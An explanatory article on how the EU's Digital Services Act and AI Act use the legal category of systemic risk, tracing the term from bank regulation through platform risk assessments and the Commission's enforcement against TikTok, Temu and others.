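# Systemic risk in EU digital law: fundamental rights and catastrophic AI risk in one legal category

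## Two EU laws and two kinds of concern about AI

Systemic risk is a legal category in two laws of the European Union (EU). The Digital Services Act (DSA) of 2022 regulates online platforms, search engines and other services that carry other people's content. The AI Act of 2024 regulates artificial intelligence. Each law requires a small number of very large companies to look for systemic risks in what they offer and reduce them, though the term has a slightly different meaning in each.

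The AI Act's category of systemic risk is unusually wide. Recital 110, an explanatory paragraph that precedes the binding rules, gives examples of the systemic risks that general-purpose AI models could pose. These include models that make it easier to develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons, models that copy themselves, and "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", which means roughly that a model does things its makers did not want and cannot readily stop. The same sentence also lists harmful bias, discrimination, disinformation and harm to privacy. A model that ranks women's job applications below men's and a model that escapes human control can therefore both come under one legal term. But the two problems differ in most of the ways that matter to a regulator, such as how often the harm occurs, how to measure it and how to prevent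 it.

### What each law regulates, and who enforces it

The DSA governs intermediaries, meaning companies that transmit, store or publish what others supply. They include social networks, marketplaces, app stores and travel sites. Platforms must, for example, tell users why they removed a post and let them appeal. The duties grow with size, and the heaviest fall on very large platforms, defined here as platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of its population. Only these companies must assess and reduce what the DSA calls systemic risks, which include the spread of illegal content and threats to fundamental rights. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, leads supervision of these extra duties. National authorities called Digital Services Coordinators supervise the platforms established in their own countries. According to the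 Commission's *Digital Services Act* (2025), the law took effect for very large platforms in August 2023 and for most other services in February 2024.

The AI Act covers AI systems and general-purpose AI models, and the difference between them matters throughout the dispute over systemic risk. Article 3 defines an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, content or decisions. A general-purpose AI model can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and developers can build it into many different products. A chatbot on a phone, for example, is a system built on a general-purpose model that may also run a coding tool and a customer-service line. *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026), a note for the European Parliament's research service, lists OpenAI's GPT-5, Google's Gemini 3 and Mistral Large 3 as examples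 of general-purpose models.

The Act binds mainly providers, who develop a system or model and put it on the EU market under their own name, and deployers, who use a system in their work. Providers that offer a model in the EU have the same duties whether they are based in California or Paris.

National authorities supervise most AI systems, while the Commission alone supervises general-purpose models. It does this through the AI Office, which is part of the Commission; under Article 3, references to the AI Office in the law mean the Commission. Providers of general-purpose models have had duties since August 2025, but the Commission gained the power to enforce them only on 2 August 2026. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, its officials can now demand information, obtain access to a model to test it, require a provider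 to reduce a risk, fine the provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, or ask it to restrict or withdraw the model. The Commission prefers to begin with what it calls technical compliance dialogues and to use its formal powers only when these are not enough.

The AI Office's remit has also grown. In July 2026, the directly elected European Parliament and the Council of member states' ministers, which must both agree to EU laws of this kind, adopted the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the AI Act. With some exceptions, the AI Office now also supervises AI systems whose provider made the underlying model, and AI systems inside very large platforms. It is uncertain whether the office has enough staff for this work. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain, which judged the office's planned staff and budget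 inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for the supervision of general-purpose models by 2030. At the national level, Marcelin counted only eight of the 27 member states on the Commission's list of national contact points in March 2026, seven months after the deadline for naming them.

### Regulations, articles, recitals and codes

Both laws are regulations. According to *Regulation*, an entry in the EU's official legal database, EUR-Lex, a regulation binds everyone to whom it applies, in every member state, without national parliaments having to pass their own laws. People can rely on it directly before national courts. A directive, the other common form of EU legislation, sets a result and leaves each country to write the rules that achieve it.

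A regulation's binding rules are in its numbered articles. The recitals, numbered paragraphs in the preamble, explain what the lawmakers wanted and why. The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, ruled on their status in *Nilsson & Ors* (1998), a Swedish criminal case involving EU rules on pedigree cattle. It held that a preamble has no binding legal force and that nobody can rely on it to depart from the actual provisions. Courts do consult recitals to establish the purpose of an ambiguous article.

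Recital 110 cannot by itself oblige a company to test a model for bias or for knowledge of bioweapons. But the binding definition of systemic risk, in Article 3(65), is general. It covers harm to public health, to safety and public security, to fundamental rights, and to society as a whole, but does not mention bias, weapons or loss of control. The recital names all three, so readers have to consult it to learn which concrete dangers the lawmakers had in mind.

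The AI Act sets out model providers' duties only briefly, and a code of practice describes in detail what a provider might do to meet them. Signing is voluntary. Providers who sign the Code of Practice of July 2025 can point to it as a way of showing that they comply with the Act, and the Commission reports that most of the relevant companies have signed. The legal protection they get is modest. Recital 41 of the Digital Omnibus describes such codes as having "limited legal effect" and adds that they do not create a presumption of conformity. A company gains that presumption by following an official technical standard, and the authorities then assume that it complies unless they can show that it doesn't. The code can still matter a good deal in practice because it is the most detailed account available of what a provider should test for, which is why its drafting drew so much argument.

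### Why market laws protect fundamental rights

The EU can pass laws only where its member states have given it the power to do so in the treaties. The treaties give it no general power to legislate on human rights, and they leave national security mainly to the member states. They do give it broad power over the single market, in which goods and services move freely between member states. Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union lets the EU align national laws where this helps that market work. For example, if each member state wrote its own rules for social networks or AI, a company operating across the EU would have to satisfy 27 sets of rules, and the EU could replace them with a single set.

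The Digital Services Act (2022) cites Article 114 as its legal basis. The AI Act cites both Article 114 and Article 16, which concerns personal data. Each law has two stated aims. Under Article 1 of the AI Act, the purpose is to improve the internal market and encourage the use of trustworthy AI, while ensuring a high level of protection for health, safety and the fundamental rights in the Charter.

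The Charter of Fundamental Rights is the EU's bill of rights. Among other things, it protects human dignity, private life, personal data, freedom of expression, non-discrimination, the rights of the child and the freedom to conduct a business. These rights often conflict, and lawmakers must show that they have balanced them. For example, the recent Digital Omnibus bans AI systems that produce sexual images of real people without their consent. Recital 14 acknowledges that the ban interferes with freedom of expression and the freedom to conduct a business. It justifies this interference on the grounds that the ban protects the rights of the people depicted and is narrowly drafted.

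Because its legal basis is the market, the AI Act protects rights in a form borrowed from product law. The CMPF, a media pluralism research centre at the European University Institute in Florence, describes this approach as oriented towards product safety. A manufacturer of lifts or medical devices assesses the dangers of its product, reduces them and documents the work before selling it, and an authority can order a recall. The AI Act requires much the same of AI companies, but adds discrimination to the dangers. The Act also groups bodily harm with violations of rights outside its rules on systemic risk. Article 3(49) defines a "serious incident" with an AI system as one that leads to a death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, or a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights.

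### From dangerous uses to capable models

The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, published in April 2021, sorted AI by what people use it for, and most of the law still does. The Commission's *AI Act* page describes four levels of risk. The top level now contains nine prohibited practices, including social scoring and emotion recognition at work or in school. Next are high-risk uses, which the law permits under strict conditions. These include software that sorts CVs, scores exams or decides who gets a loan, and safety components in transport or surgery. Chatbots and deepfakes are subject to transparency duties. Everything else is largely free of new obligations.

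Sorting by use works well for a program that does one job, but a general-purpose model can summarise a contract, screen job applicants and explain a laboratory method. Its provider may never learn which of these a customer had in mind. The 2021 draft had no specific rules for such models. Smuha recounts in *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689* that lawmakers added such rules only after generative AI had spread. The rules form a separate chapter that attaches duties to the model, whatever anyone later builds with it.

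That chapter has two tiers. Every provider of a general-purpose model must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. The upper tier adds duties for providers of models with systemic risk. Recital 114 of the AI Act mentions model evaluations, particularly before a model first goes on the market, and adequate cybersecurity. It also mentions adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave.

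The Act's duties for high-risk uses were due to apply from August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus postponed them to December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products. These duties are the part of the Act that deals most directly with discrimination by AI. The rules on models with systemic risk already apply, and the delay makes it more important whether they cover bias.

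### The two concerns

People who focus on fundamental rights worry about how AI in ordinary use affects individuals, groups and public life. The Commission gives the example of a person whom an AI system unfairly turns down for a job or a public benefit, and who cannot find out why. They also worry about surveillance, sexual deepfakes, and an online public sphere full of false or manipulative material. Much of the evidence concerns harm that has already happened, and comes from complaints, court cases, journalists' investigations, and audits in which researchers compare how a system treats different groups. The usual remedies are limits on particular uses, an assessment of the effect on rights before deployment, openness towards outside researchers, and a way for injured people to complain and obtain redress. This view is common among civil-liberties and digital-rights groups, consumer organisations,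 equality bodies, data protection authorities and many legal scholars.

In *The Digital Services Act Meets the AI Act*, Calvet-Bademunt and Barata (2024) defend free expression by criticising the vagueness of systemic risk in both laws, rather than by calling for a longer list of risks. They point out that governments often restrict speech in the name of public health or public security, and that the Commission, a political body, enforces the duties on both platforms and AI models. On this view, a broad category could itself threaten rights.

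People who focus on catastrophic risk fear harm on a very large scale: a pandemic engineered with a model's help, attacks on power grids or hospitals, or AI that people can no longer direct or shut down. The worst of these events have not happened, so the evidence is more indirect. Researchers test what models can do, look for dangerous behaviour in controlled experiments, study smaller incidents and reason about what more capable models could do. This evidence can show that a model has an ability, but it is much harder to establish how likely anyone is to use that ability to cause a disaster, or how a model would behave outside the test. Because such harm might be irreversible, people with this concern favour early measures that apply to the developer: testing before release, protection of the model against theft, limits fixed in advance beyond which a company must add safeguards or stop,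 and prompt reporting of incidents. Nonprofit AI safety groups, government institutes that test advanced models, specialists in biological and computer security, and some AI developers share this concern.

Article 3(2) of the AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity, which can cover both kinds of concern. A biased hiring tool in wide use is almost certain to harm someone, but the harm to each person is limited. An engineered pandemic is unlikely in any one year but could kill millions. The definition doesn't specify how a provider should weigh one against the other, and many human-rights lawyers would object to weighing them at all, because they regard discrimination as a wrong to the person who suffers it, regardless of the total harm.

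Many people hold both concerns, and some dangers raise both. A model that can shift the opinions of millions of voters without their noticing violates individual rights and could also do lasting damage to a whole society. The Commission also puts the two together in *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), which describes the upper tier as addressing risks of large-scale harm, such as CBRN incidents, loss of control, cyber offence, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights.

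## What makes a risk systemic

The term systemic risk comes from finance. Economists and bank regulators used it for decades before the EU applied it to platforms and AI models. They never fully agreed on what it meant, but they roughly agreed that the system was banks, markets, and the loans and payments between them. The two digital laws use the term for risks to elections, public health and fundamental rights, where it is much less clear what the system is or how it would break down.

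### Definitions from finance

*What Is Systemic Risk* (Kaufman and Scott, 2003) gives one of the most cited definitions of systemic risk, as the risk of breakdowns in an entire system rather than in its individual parts. When one bank closes because its managers lent badly, only a part has broken down, but when dozens close within weeks, the system itself may have broken down.

Kaufman and Scott found that writers on banking used "systemic risk" for three different events. The first is a big shock that hits most of the economy at almost the same time. The second is a chain reaction, in which one bank fails, the banks that lent to it lose so much that they fail too, and the losses pass on to their own lenders. The third is a common shock, in which one bank fails and depositors and investors pull their money out of banks that look similar, including sound ones, until they have had time to work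 out which are safe. This can happen even if the banks have not lent to each other.

Schwarcz (2008), in *Systemic Risk*, quotes Kaufman's definition of systemic risk as the probability that an event will set off "a series of successive losses along a chain" of institutions or markets. He compares it with two other definitions and finds that they disagree about both the trigger and the damage. His own definition requires a shock that causes a chain of failures, or a chain of significant losses at financial institutions, and as a result makes capital scarcer or more expensive. The harm must therefore reach businesses outside the chain, which can no longer borrow on reasonable terms. Schwarcz explains that such risk calls for regulation because a bank keeps the profit from a risky loan while other people bear much of the damage if the bank's failure spreads, so no bank has enough reason to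 hold back.

After the 2008 financial crisis, the EU set up the European Systemic Risk Board, a public body that monitors the financial system as a whole and issues warnings and recommendations. Article 2(c) of its founding law, *Regulation (EU) No 1092/2010* (2010), defined systemic risk as "a risk of disruption in the financial system" that could seriously harm the internal market and the real economy, meaning the economy outside finance. *The Reduction of Systemic Risk in the United States Financial System* quotes a very similar definition from a 2009 report by the International Monetary Fund and two other international bodies. In 2019 the EU reworded Article 2(c) so that damage to the real economy of a single member state can now be enough, if it also threatens the functioning of the internal market.

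Under Article 2(c), any disruption qualifies if its consequences could be serious enough, even without a chain. But the regulation defines the system as all financial institutions, markets, products and market infrastructures, and Recital 9 gives three main criteria for judging how important one part of it is: its size, how easily other parts could take over its work, and how closely it is linked to them. The regulation also requires the board to develop a "risk dashboard" of indicators with the EU's financial supervisors. So a public body assesses the risk to the whole system, whereas the DSA and the AI Act leave the first assessment to the companies.

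### How one bank's failure spreads

An example with invented numbers shows how a chain reaction works. Bank A fails because it made bad property loans. Bank B had lent money to A, Bank C to B, and Bank D to C. A bank's capital is the amount by which its assets exceed its debts, and the bank fails if its losses are greater than its capital. For simplicity, suppose that anyone who has lent to a failed bank loses 60% of the loan, though in reality the rate would differ from bank to bank.

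| Bank | Lent to | Loan (€ million) | Loss at 60% (€ million) | Capital (€ million) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | A | 100 | 60 | 50 | Fails |
| C | B | 80 | 48 | 40 | Fails |
| D | C | 70 | 42 | 60 | Survives with 18 |

C fails although it never lent A anything. D has enough capital to absorb its loss, and the chain stops there.

Now suppose that lenders lose only 49%. B loses €49 million, survives with €1 million of capital and can still repay C, so C and D lose nothing. At 51%, B and C fail as well as A, so a difference of two percentage points raises the number of failed banks from one to three. An inspector who looked only at A's accounts could not have known this, because it also depends on who had lent to whom and how much capital each lender had.

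Kaufman and Scott thought that such chains were rare in practice. When Continental Illinois, the seventh-largest bank in the United States, failed in 1984, nearly 2,300 other banks had deposits with it or had lent it money. The federal deposit insurer protected all the creditors, so no bank lost anything. Congressional staff calculated that without that protection, a loss of 60 cents on the dollar would have made 27 banks insolvent, and a loss of 10 cents would have made none insolvent. Most of the banks had kept their exposure small relative to their capital.

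But Kaufman and Scott were writing before the 2008 crisis, and the older history is also disputed. Schwarcz cites one study that attributes between a third and a half of bank failures in the Great Depression to contagion and chains of illiquidity, and another that attributes them mainly to the banks' own weaknesses. How often systemic risk occurs also depends on how it is defined. Kaufman and Scott point out that it occurs most often if the term simply means a big shock.

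### Risks from systems, risks to systems and very large risks

In *Charting systemic risk management as a regulatory paradigm in EU digital legislation*, Palumbo (2026) distinguishes two ways to read "systemic" in the DSA and the AI Act. A risk could be systemic because it comes from a system, made up of a technology and the people and institutions that use it, or because it endangers a whole system in society, such as the one through which citizens get their news. In everyday use, people also call a risk systemic when they only mean it is very large.

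A risk can be systemic in one of these senses without the others. Suppose that a social network suggests a woman's new account to the violent former partner she is hiding from. This danger comes from a system because it arises, without anyone intending it, from the way contact lists, phone numbers and a ranking program interact. She could be killed, but if such cases are rare, no social system is at risk. An arsonist who burns down the only warehouse holding a small country's ballot papers the night before a vote endangers its electoral system with a can of petrol and may not injure anyone. One worker's mistake at a drug factory could do very large harm by poisoning 50,000 people, but the health system continues to work if hospitals can treat the victims and the factory can recall the batch.

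Schwarcz warned against using "systemic risk" as a political label for any large financial failure. He also distinguished it from "systematic" risk, the ordinary market swings that affect almost every investor. Other writers use the term "systemic risk" more loosely. Limn's *Systems at Risk as Risk to the System* applies it to large-scale disasters that involve extreme uncertainty and perhaps irreversible harm, which is close to what people worried about catastrophic AI risk have in mind.

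Palumbo thinks that the EU laws cover both risks from systems and risks to systems. His main argument is that the new category would have no purpose if it covered only risks from systems, because anyone assessing an ordinary risk that arises in a system already has to consider how it spreads there. He concludes that lawmakers meant to add harm to society's own systems. The recitals of both laws support this reading, since they refer to large-scale harm to society. The argument isn't conclusive, because lawmakers might just have wanted a name for the extra duties of the largest companies, and Palumbo accepts that other interpretations are plausible.

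The choice matters a good deal for fundamental rights, because they protect individuals. Suppose many employers sort CVs with the same AI model, and it ranks women slightly too low. Someone looking for risks from a system would ask how the bias passes from the model into hiring tools, and how many women lose interviews because of it. Someone looking for risks to a system would ask whether women now meet the same obstacle at every employer, so that the labour market as a whole no longer gives them a fair chance. Tests of the model could answer part of the first question, but the second also requires information about who uses the model across the economy, which its provider may not have. Palumbo doesn't choose between these approaches to rights. He regards the choice as normative and thinks legal interpretation alone cannot settle it.

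### Four dimensions of systemic risk

Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, collected definitions from finance, nuclear safety and the study of complex systems, and drew four dimensions from them:

- **Scale:** the harm affects a large part of a system.
- **Collective harm:** the damage can be greater than the sum of the injuries to individuals, for instance when a social institution stops working.
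- **Irreversibility:** the damage may be lasting or permanent.
- **Complexity:** the parts interact, so a failure can cascade in ways that nobody can fully predict.

They then apply these dimensions to discrimination. A single biased chatbot answer is not a systemic risk, but a model trained on skewed data can repeat the bias in millions of interactions and affect a substantial part of a protected group across the EU. The stereotypes it reinforces can influence employment, housing and credit at once, and each disadvantage makes the others worse. Correcting the model later would not undo the effects of years of exclusion.

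Of the dimensions, irreversibility has the weakest basis in the older definitions. None of the seven definitions that Hacker and colleagues reproduce mentions it, and Kaufman and Scott describe how money can flow back to sound banks after a panic. There is still good reason to include it, because an apology or a software update cannot bring back people who died in a pandemic or give someone the career they missed.

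The framework also sets no threshold for how much of each dimension a risk needs. Hacker and colleagues test three harms, discrimination, false information generated by AI, and environmental damage, and all three qualify. The framework is better at excluding isolated incidents. In one of their examples, ChatGPT falsely linked a Norwegian man to the murder of children. They regard this as a serious harm to him, but not necessarily a systemic risk if such cases remain exceptional.

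Hacker and colleagues also describe four ways AI can create systemic risk. Many services may depend on one faulty model, or several models may fail in the same way. A platform may spread a model's output, or an institution such as a police force may build a model into its decisions. In each case, much of the danger comes from how people and organisations connect and use the technology, as it did with the loans between banks. This account fits a biased hiring model better than a model that helps one person make a pathogen, because much of that danger comes from what the model can do.

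### The missing theory of social systems

The bank example worked because it specified the parts of the system (banks), the links between them (loans) and the point at which a part fails (when losses exceed capital). Michele Loi, Matteo Fabbri and Andrea Ferrario argue in *Regulating the Undefined* (2025), as Palumbo reports it, that there is no comparable unified theory of systemic risk for society as an interconnected system. The parts of a democracy might be voters, parties, newspapers or courts, and the links between them might be votes, money or attention. There is also no agreed point at which a democracy has failed. If turnout falls by five points, online abuse may have kept people at home, or fewer people may have been interested in the election.

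This makes a company's risk assessment hard to check. Hacker and colleagues write that experts from different disciplines can model the same risk in legitimate but incompatible ways, and that neither companies nor regulators have a principled way to reconcile these models. Loi and his co-authors call this the "convergence problem". Before an election, for example, a computer scientist might count how often a platform recommends false stories, a political scientist might survey voters' trust in the result, and a lawyer might look for unjustified limits on speech. They could reach different conclusions without any of them making a mistake. According to Palumbo, even the Commission's guidance under the DSA offers no theory of systemic risk and assumes that everyone already understands the concept.

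Palumbo suggests starting with the EU's constitutional law. The treaties and the Charter protect democracy, public health and fundamental rights. These commitments can help to show which social systems matter, and can identify interests that neither digital law lists, such as sustainability. But we cannot learn from a treaty how a recommendation algorithm damages public debate, or how much damage is too much. Palumbo concludes that the research needed to answer such questions does not yet exist.

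A more practical answer is to begin with particular cases. Marsh (2024), in *Researching Systemic Risks under the Digital Services Act*, describes a project in which AlgorithmWatch discussed possible systemic risks with outside researchers and collected real examples. Marsh found that many of the difficulties were practical rather than conceptual, and that researchers were willing and able to contribute evidence despite the vague definition. This suggests that work can begin without a theory. Case studies can establish that harm occurred and how, but they don't settle when a collection of harms becomes systemic.

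Financial regulators also started work without a precise definition of systemic risk. *Defining Systemic Risk Operationally*, a chapter written about six years after Kaufman and Scott's article, found the term still "vague and amorphous", yet by the end of 2010 the EU had a board to monitor such risk. Some of the board's methods could be applied to platforms and AI models. Regulators can ask how many people use a platform or model, how easily they could switch to another, and how many other services depend on it, without first agreeing on a theory of democracy. The answers would show where a failure could matter most, but regulators would still have to decide what counts as a failure. In finance, failure is usually visible in defaults, prices and lost capital.

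The missing theory is a bigger problem for some risks than for others. Epidemiologists have models of how infections spread, and engineers have models of how power grids fail, so people assessing some catastrophic risks can use those models. People assessing harm to public debate have no comparable model, so their conclusions will be easier to dispute, even where the harm is just as serious.

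## Systemic risk in the Digital Services Act

The DSA does not define systemic risk. CMPF contrasts it with the AI Act, which does, although the AI Act's drafters borrowed some of the DSA's wording. The DSA instead names four groups of risks that every very large platform must examine each year. What counts as a systemic risk therefore depends a good deal on what companies write in their assessments and what the Commission accepts.

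### Four groups of risks

Article 34(1) requires platforms to "diligently identify, analyse and assess" the systemic risks in the EU that stem from the design, functioning or use of their services. The assessment must cover:

- the spread of illegal content, such as child sexual abuse material, illegal hate speech or offers of unsafe toys
- negative effects on fundamental rights, including privacy, freedom of expression, non-discrimination and the rights of the child
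- negative effects on civic discourse, elections and public security
- negative effects in relation to gender-based violence, public health and minors, and serious harm to people's physical and mental well-being

The DSA's categories of systemic risk overlap and vary widely in precision. Lawyers can look up what makes a post illegal, but "civic discourse" is not an established legal term and the DSA doesn't explain it. *Governing platforms through corporate risk management* (Griffin, 2025) compares the list to an imaginary encyclopaedia, from a text by Jorge Luis Borges, that sorts animals into groups such as stray dogs, sirens and those belonging to the emperor. It also quotes the legal scholar Martin Husovec, who describes the duty as addressing risks to "everything we cherish".

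The word "systemic" barely narrows the list, because the DSA sets no threshold for how many people a risk must affect or how long the harm must last. Under Recital 79, companies should consider the severity and probability of each risk. But as Griffin points out, researchers still disagree about whether platforms cause political polarisation or poor mental health in children, so any estimate of probability is open to dispute.

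Article 34(2) lists the possible causes of systemic risk that a company must examine. They include its recommender systems (the programs that choose which posts, videos or products each user sees), content moderation, terms and conditions, advertising and data handling. The company must also consider whether people deliberately manipulate the service, for instance with networks of fake accounts, and whether risks vary by region and language. A filter that catches most threats in German, for example, may miss the same threats in Maltese.

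### From designation to a fine

Under Article 33, the European Commission designates services that reach 45 million users, and the extra duties apply four months later. It designated 19 services in April 2023. By 6 November 2026 its list had grown to 28, with WhatsApp, Reddit, Roblox and ChatGPT (as a search engine) among that year's additions. Designation depends only on size, so Wikipedia and Pornhub have the same duties. If a service stays below the threshold for a whole year, the Commission ends the designation.

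Each platform must assess its risks at least once a year, and before it introduces a function that is likely to have a critical impact on those risks. The Commission invoked the second rule in April 2024, after TikTok launched TikTok Lite, an app that rewarded people for watching videos, in France and Spain. The Commission suspected that TikTok had not first assessed whether the rewards could be addictive. TikTok suspended the rewards within days and, in August 2024, made a binding commitment to withdraw them from the EU.

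Article 35 requires the platform to reduce the risks with "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures. The platform might redesign a feature, adjust its recommender system, hire more moderators or add age checks. It must also consider how each measure affects fundamental rights, since a filter that removes more hate speech will usually also remove more lawful speech.

When an emergency such as a war or a pandemic seriously threatens public security or public health, Article 36 allows the Commission to require platforms to assess whether their services contribute to the threat and to take action. These requirements can last up to three months at first. The Commission must first have a recommendation from the European Board for Digital Services, which is made up of the national Digital Services Coordinators.

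Under Article 37, the platform pays an independent organisation to audit it at least once a year. The auditor gives an opinion that is positive, positive with comments, or negative. If the opinion is negative or positive with comments, the platform has one month to set out how it will follow the auditor's recommendations or to justify not following them.

The company sends its assessment and the audit to the Commission and its national coordinator, and must publish them within three months of receiving the audit. Griffin notes that publication can come a year after the assessment. The first platforms had to complete their assessments in August 2023, but the public could not read them until late 2024.

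If the Commission suspects a breach, it can demand documents, open formal proceedings and send the company preliminary findings, which the company can contest. The Commission can then accept binding commitments from the company, or adopt a decision with a fine of up to 6% of the company's worldwide annual turnover. Companies can challenge such a decision in the EU courts.

### One risk from assessment to enforcement

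TikTok's "For You" feed has been through most of this procedure. The feed is a continuous stream of short videos, and its recommender system shows users more of whatever kind they watch. A 14-year-old who lingers over a few videos about loneliness or extreme dieting could end up watching hundreds. This is a risk to minors and to mental well-being, and arguably also to the rights of the child.

*Identifying and assessing systemic risks and mitigation measures* (Watolla, 2026) describes the scoring method in TikTok's published 2024 assessment. The company rates severity on five levels, based on how many people in the EU the risk affects, whether the harm extends beyond individuals to society, the kind of harm, and the groups affected. It rates probability on four levels, based on the likelihood of the harm and the volume of past cases. Like other platforms, it distinguishes between inherent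 risk, which exists before any safeguards, and residual risk, which remains after them.

TikTok's safeguards for the feed include what it calls dispersion, which mixes other subjects into a user's recommendations. Users can also refresh the feed or tap "not interested" on a video.

TikTok has published much less about how it arrives at its scores. ECNL (2026), a non-profit that works on civic freedoms, found that TikTok had rated its residual risk to fundamental rights as "Medium in Year 3" but gave no substantive information about the underlying assessment. Readers therefore cannot check whether the company judged severity and likelihood correctly.

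Commission officials can see more because they can demand internal documents. *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'* (Martin, 2026) reports that officials analysed around 20,000 videos with help from psychologists, psychiatrists and experts in system design. They deliberately chose videos that were legal and within TikTok's own rules. They argued that a video such as "what I eat in a day" may be harmless by itself but damaging as one of a thousand.

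On 6 November 2026 the Commission announced preliminary findings on both TikTok's risk assessment and its mitigation measures (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*). According to Martin, officials said that TikTok had identified some of the problems in its own assessments but had failed to analyse them properly. They judged dispersion ineffective, and found that refreshing the feed helped only briefly and that the "not interested" option stopped working after a while. They want TikTok to base recommendations on what users explicitly say they want, instead of on signals such as watch time.

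TikTok rejected the findings as "fundamentally inaccurate", according to Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'* (2026), and can still contest them. Outsiders will struggle to judge who is right, because the Commission keeps its testing methods secret so that platforms cannot game them. The case has also been slow, as the Commission opened proceedings in February 2024 and took more than two and a half years to reach a preliminary view.

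Some of the missing evidence has come out in the United States. Martin cites an internal TikTok review, first reported by Bloomberg, which revealed that the company had kept about 10% of its users as a control group, without design changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects. This is ethically troubling, but comparing users with and without a safeguard is one of the best ways to find out whether it works. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Measuring Risk* (2026) examines Meta's and TikTok's EU assessments alongside material from American lawsuits, because each can include information about minors' health that the other omits.

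### What the published assessments and audits contain

Platforms measure risk differently. In the 2024 assessments that Watolla studied, Google used no numerical scale for severity, while Snapchat used three levels, Pinterest four, and Meta, LinkedIn and X five. The table gives some of the ratings for illegal content. On Meta's scale, tier 5 is the most serious.

| Service | Risk | Before safeguards | After safeguards |
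|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | Child sexual abuse material | Tier 5 | Tier 2 |
| Facebook | Hate speech | Tier 4 | Tier 2 |
| Facebook | Intellectual property infringement | Tier 2 | Tier 2 |
| Instagram | Child sexual abuse material | Tier 4 | Tier 2 |
| Instagram | Intellectual property infringement | Tier 2 | Tier 1 |
| Pinterest | Illegal content | Medium | Low |

Facebook gives child sexual abuse material and pirated films the same residual risk rating. Its safeguards against the abuse material may be extremely good, or Meta may overrate them, but readers cannot tell which from the ratings alone. They also cannot tell whether Pinterest's "low" is better or worse than Instagram's tier 2.

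Few platforms define systemic risk, and Watolla found that those that do mostly repeat the DSA's wording. X is an exception, as its assessment describes many risks on the service as extensions of offline risks and emphasises "bad actors" who misuse it. Watolla objects that this shifts responsibility away from the company, although Article 34 expressly covers risks that stem from a platform's own design. Meta added a category that is not on the DSA's list, covering deceptive and misleading behaviour such as fraud.

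The Civil Liberties Union for Europe and the European Partnership for Democracy reviewed how platforms dealt with risks to civic discourse and elections. In the first round, they found very little data on whether mitigation worked. They accepted that the lack of a fixed template may have revealed issues that a rigid one would have missed, but thought the Commission now knew enough to set a common structure. Their later paper, *From first to second iteration*, examined the reports published in November 2025 and found no substantive change in how platforms understood and addressed these risks.

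Audits have not filled the gap. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Systemic Risk Assessment under the Digital Services Act* (2025) argues that consistent and reliable metrics would considerably strengthen both assessment and mitigation. Without them, an auditor can fairly easily check that a company held its meetings, scored its risks and wrote up its safeguards, but has much less basis for deciding whether teenagers are safer than they were a year ago. Griffin expects companies in this position to concentrate on following the right procedure, because that protects them from regulators.

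### The official overview reports

Article 35(2) requires the Board and the Commission to publish a yearly report on the most prominent and recurrent systemic risks and the best practices for reducing them. They published the first on 18 November 2025. According to a summary by the Polish regulator UKE, *First report of the Digital Services Council on systemic risks* (2025), the risks included child sexual abuse material, harm to minors, and dangerous or counterfeit products such as toys, cosmetics and explosives.

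Scott (2025), in *Assessing What an EU Report Says About Systemic Risks*, notes that companies and civil-society groups both worried that recommender systems could promote harmful or illegal content because it keeps people engaged. The civil-society groups gave gender-based violence as an example. The Board saw AI in content moderation as both a possible safeguard and a possible risk, because it can remove terrorist material quickly but makes mistakes that companies struggle to explain.

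The report mostly summarised what companies and outside groups had written. It did not name any best practices, and the Board stated that it was not evaluating whether platforms complied with the law. UKE nevertheless described the contents as "a set of effective measures", which is more than the Board had established. Watolla criticises the Board for not comparing how common each risk was across platforms or countries, and for not making clear which sources supported which claims. Watolla's criticism that the report covered only risks that had already materialised is less convincing, because in the sentence Watolla quotes as evidence, the Board says it is not giving an overview of such risks.

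In July 2026 the European Board for Digital Services (2026) published a second report, based on the assessments of 25 services. It gave more attention to minors and grouped some safeguards by type of service, such as marketplaces, social media and pornography sites. The Board again declined to call any practice good or best, and warned that nothing in the report was guidance on complying with Articles 34 and 35. Neither report specified how far a company had to reduce a risk.

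### Decisions under Articles 34 and 35

Enforcement has told companies more. By early November 2026, the Commission had issued three fines under the DSA. The earliest, €120 million against X in December 2025, did not rest on the risk duties. Peers (2026) discusses it as the Commission's first non-compliance decision, and it concerned X's blue checkmarks, its advertising archive and researchers' access to data. The main steps that do rest on Articles 34 and 35, or very probably do, are these:

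| Date | Service | Step | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | TikTok | Binding commitments | Rewards for watching videos |
| February 2026 | TikTok | Preliminary findings | Addictive design |
| May 2026 | Temu | Fine of €200 million | Illegal products |
| July 2026 | Facebook and Instagram | Preliminary findings | Addictive design |
| July 2026 | AliExpress | Fine of €550 million | Probably illegal products |
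| November 2026 | TikTok | Preliminary findings | Recommender system |
| November 2026 | Temu | Preliminary findings | Illegal products |

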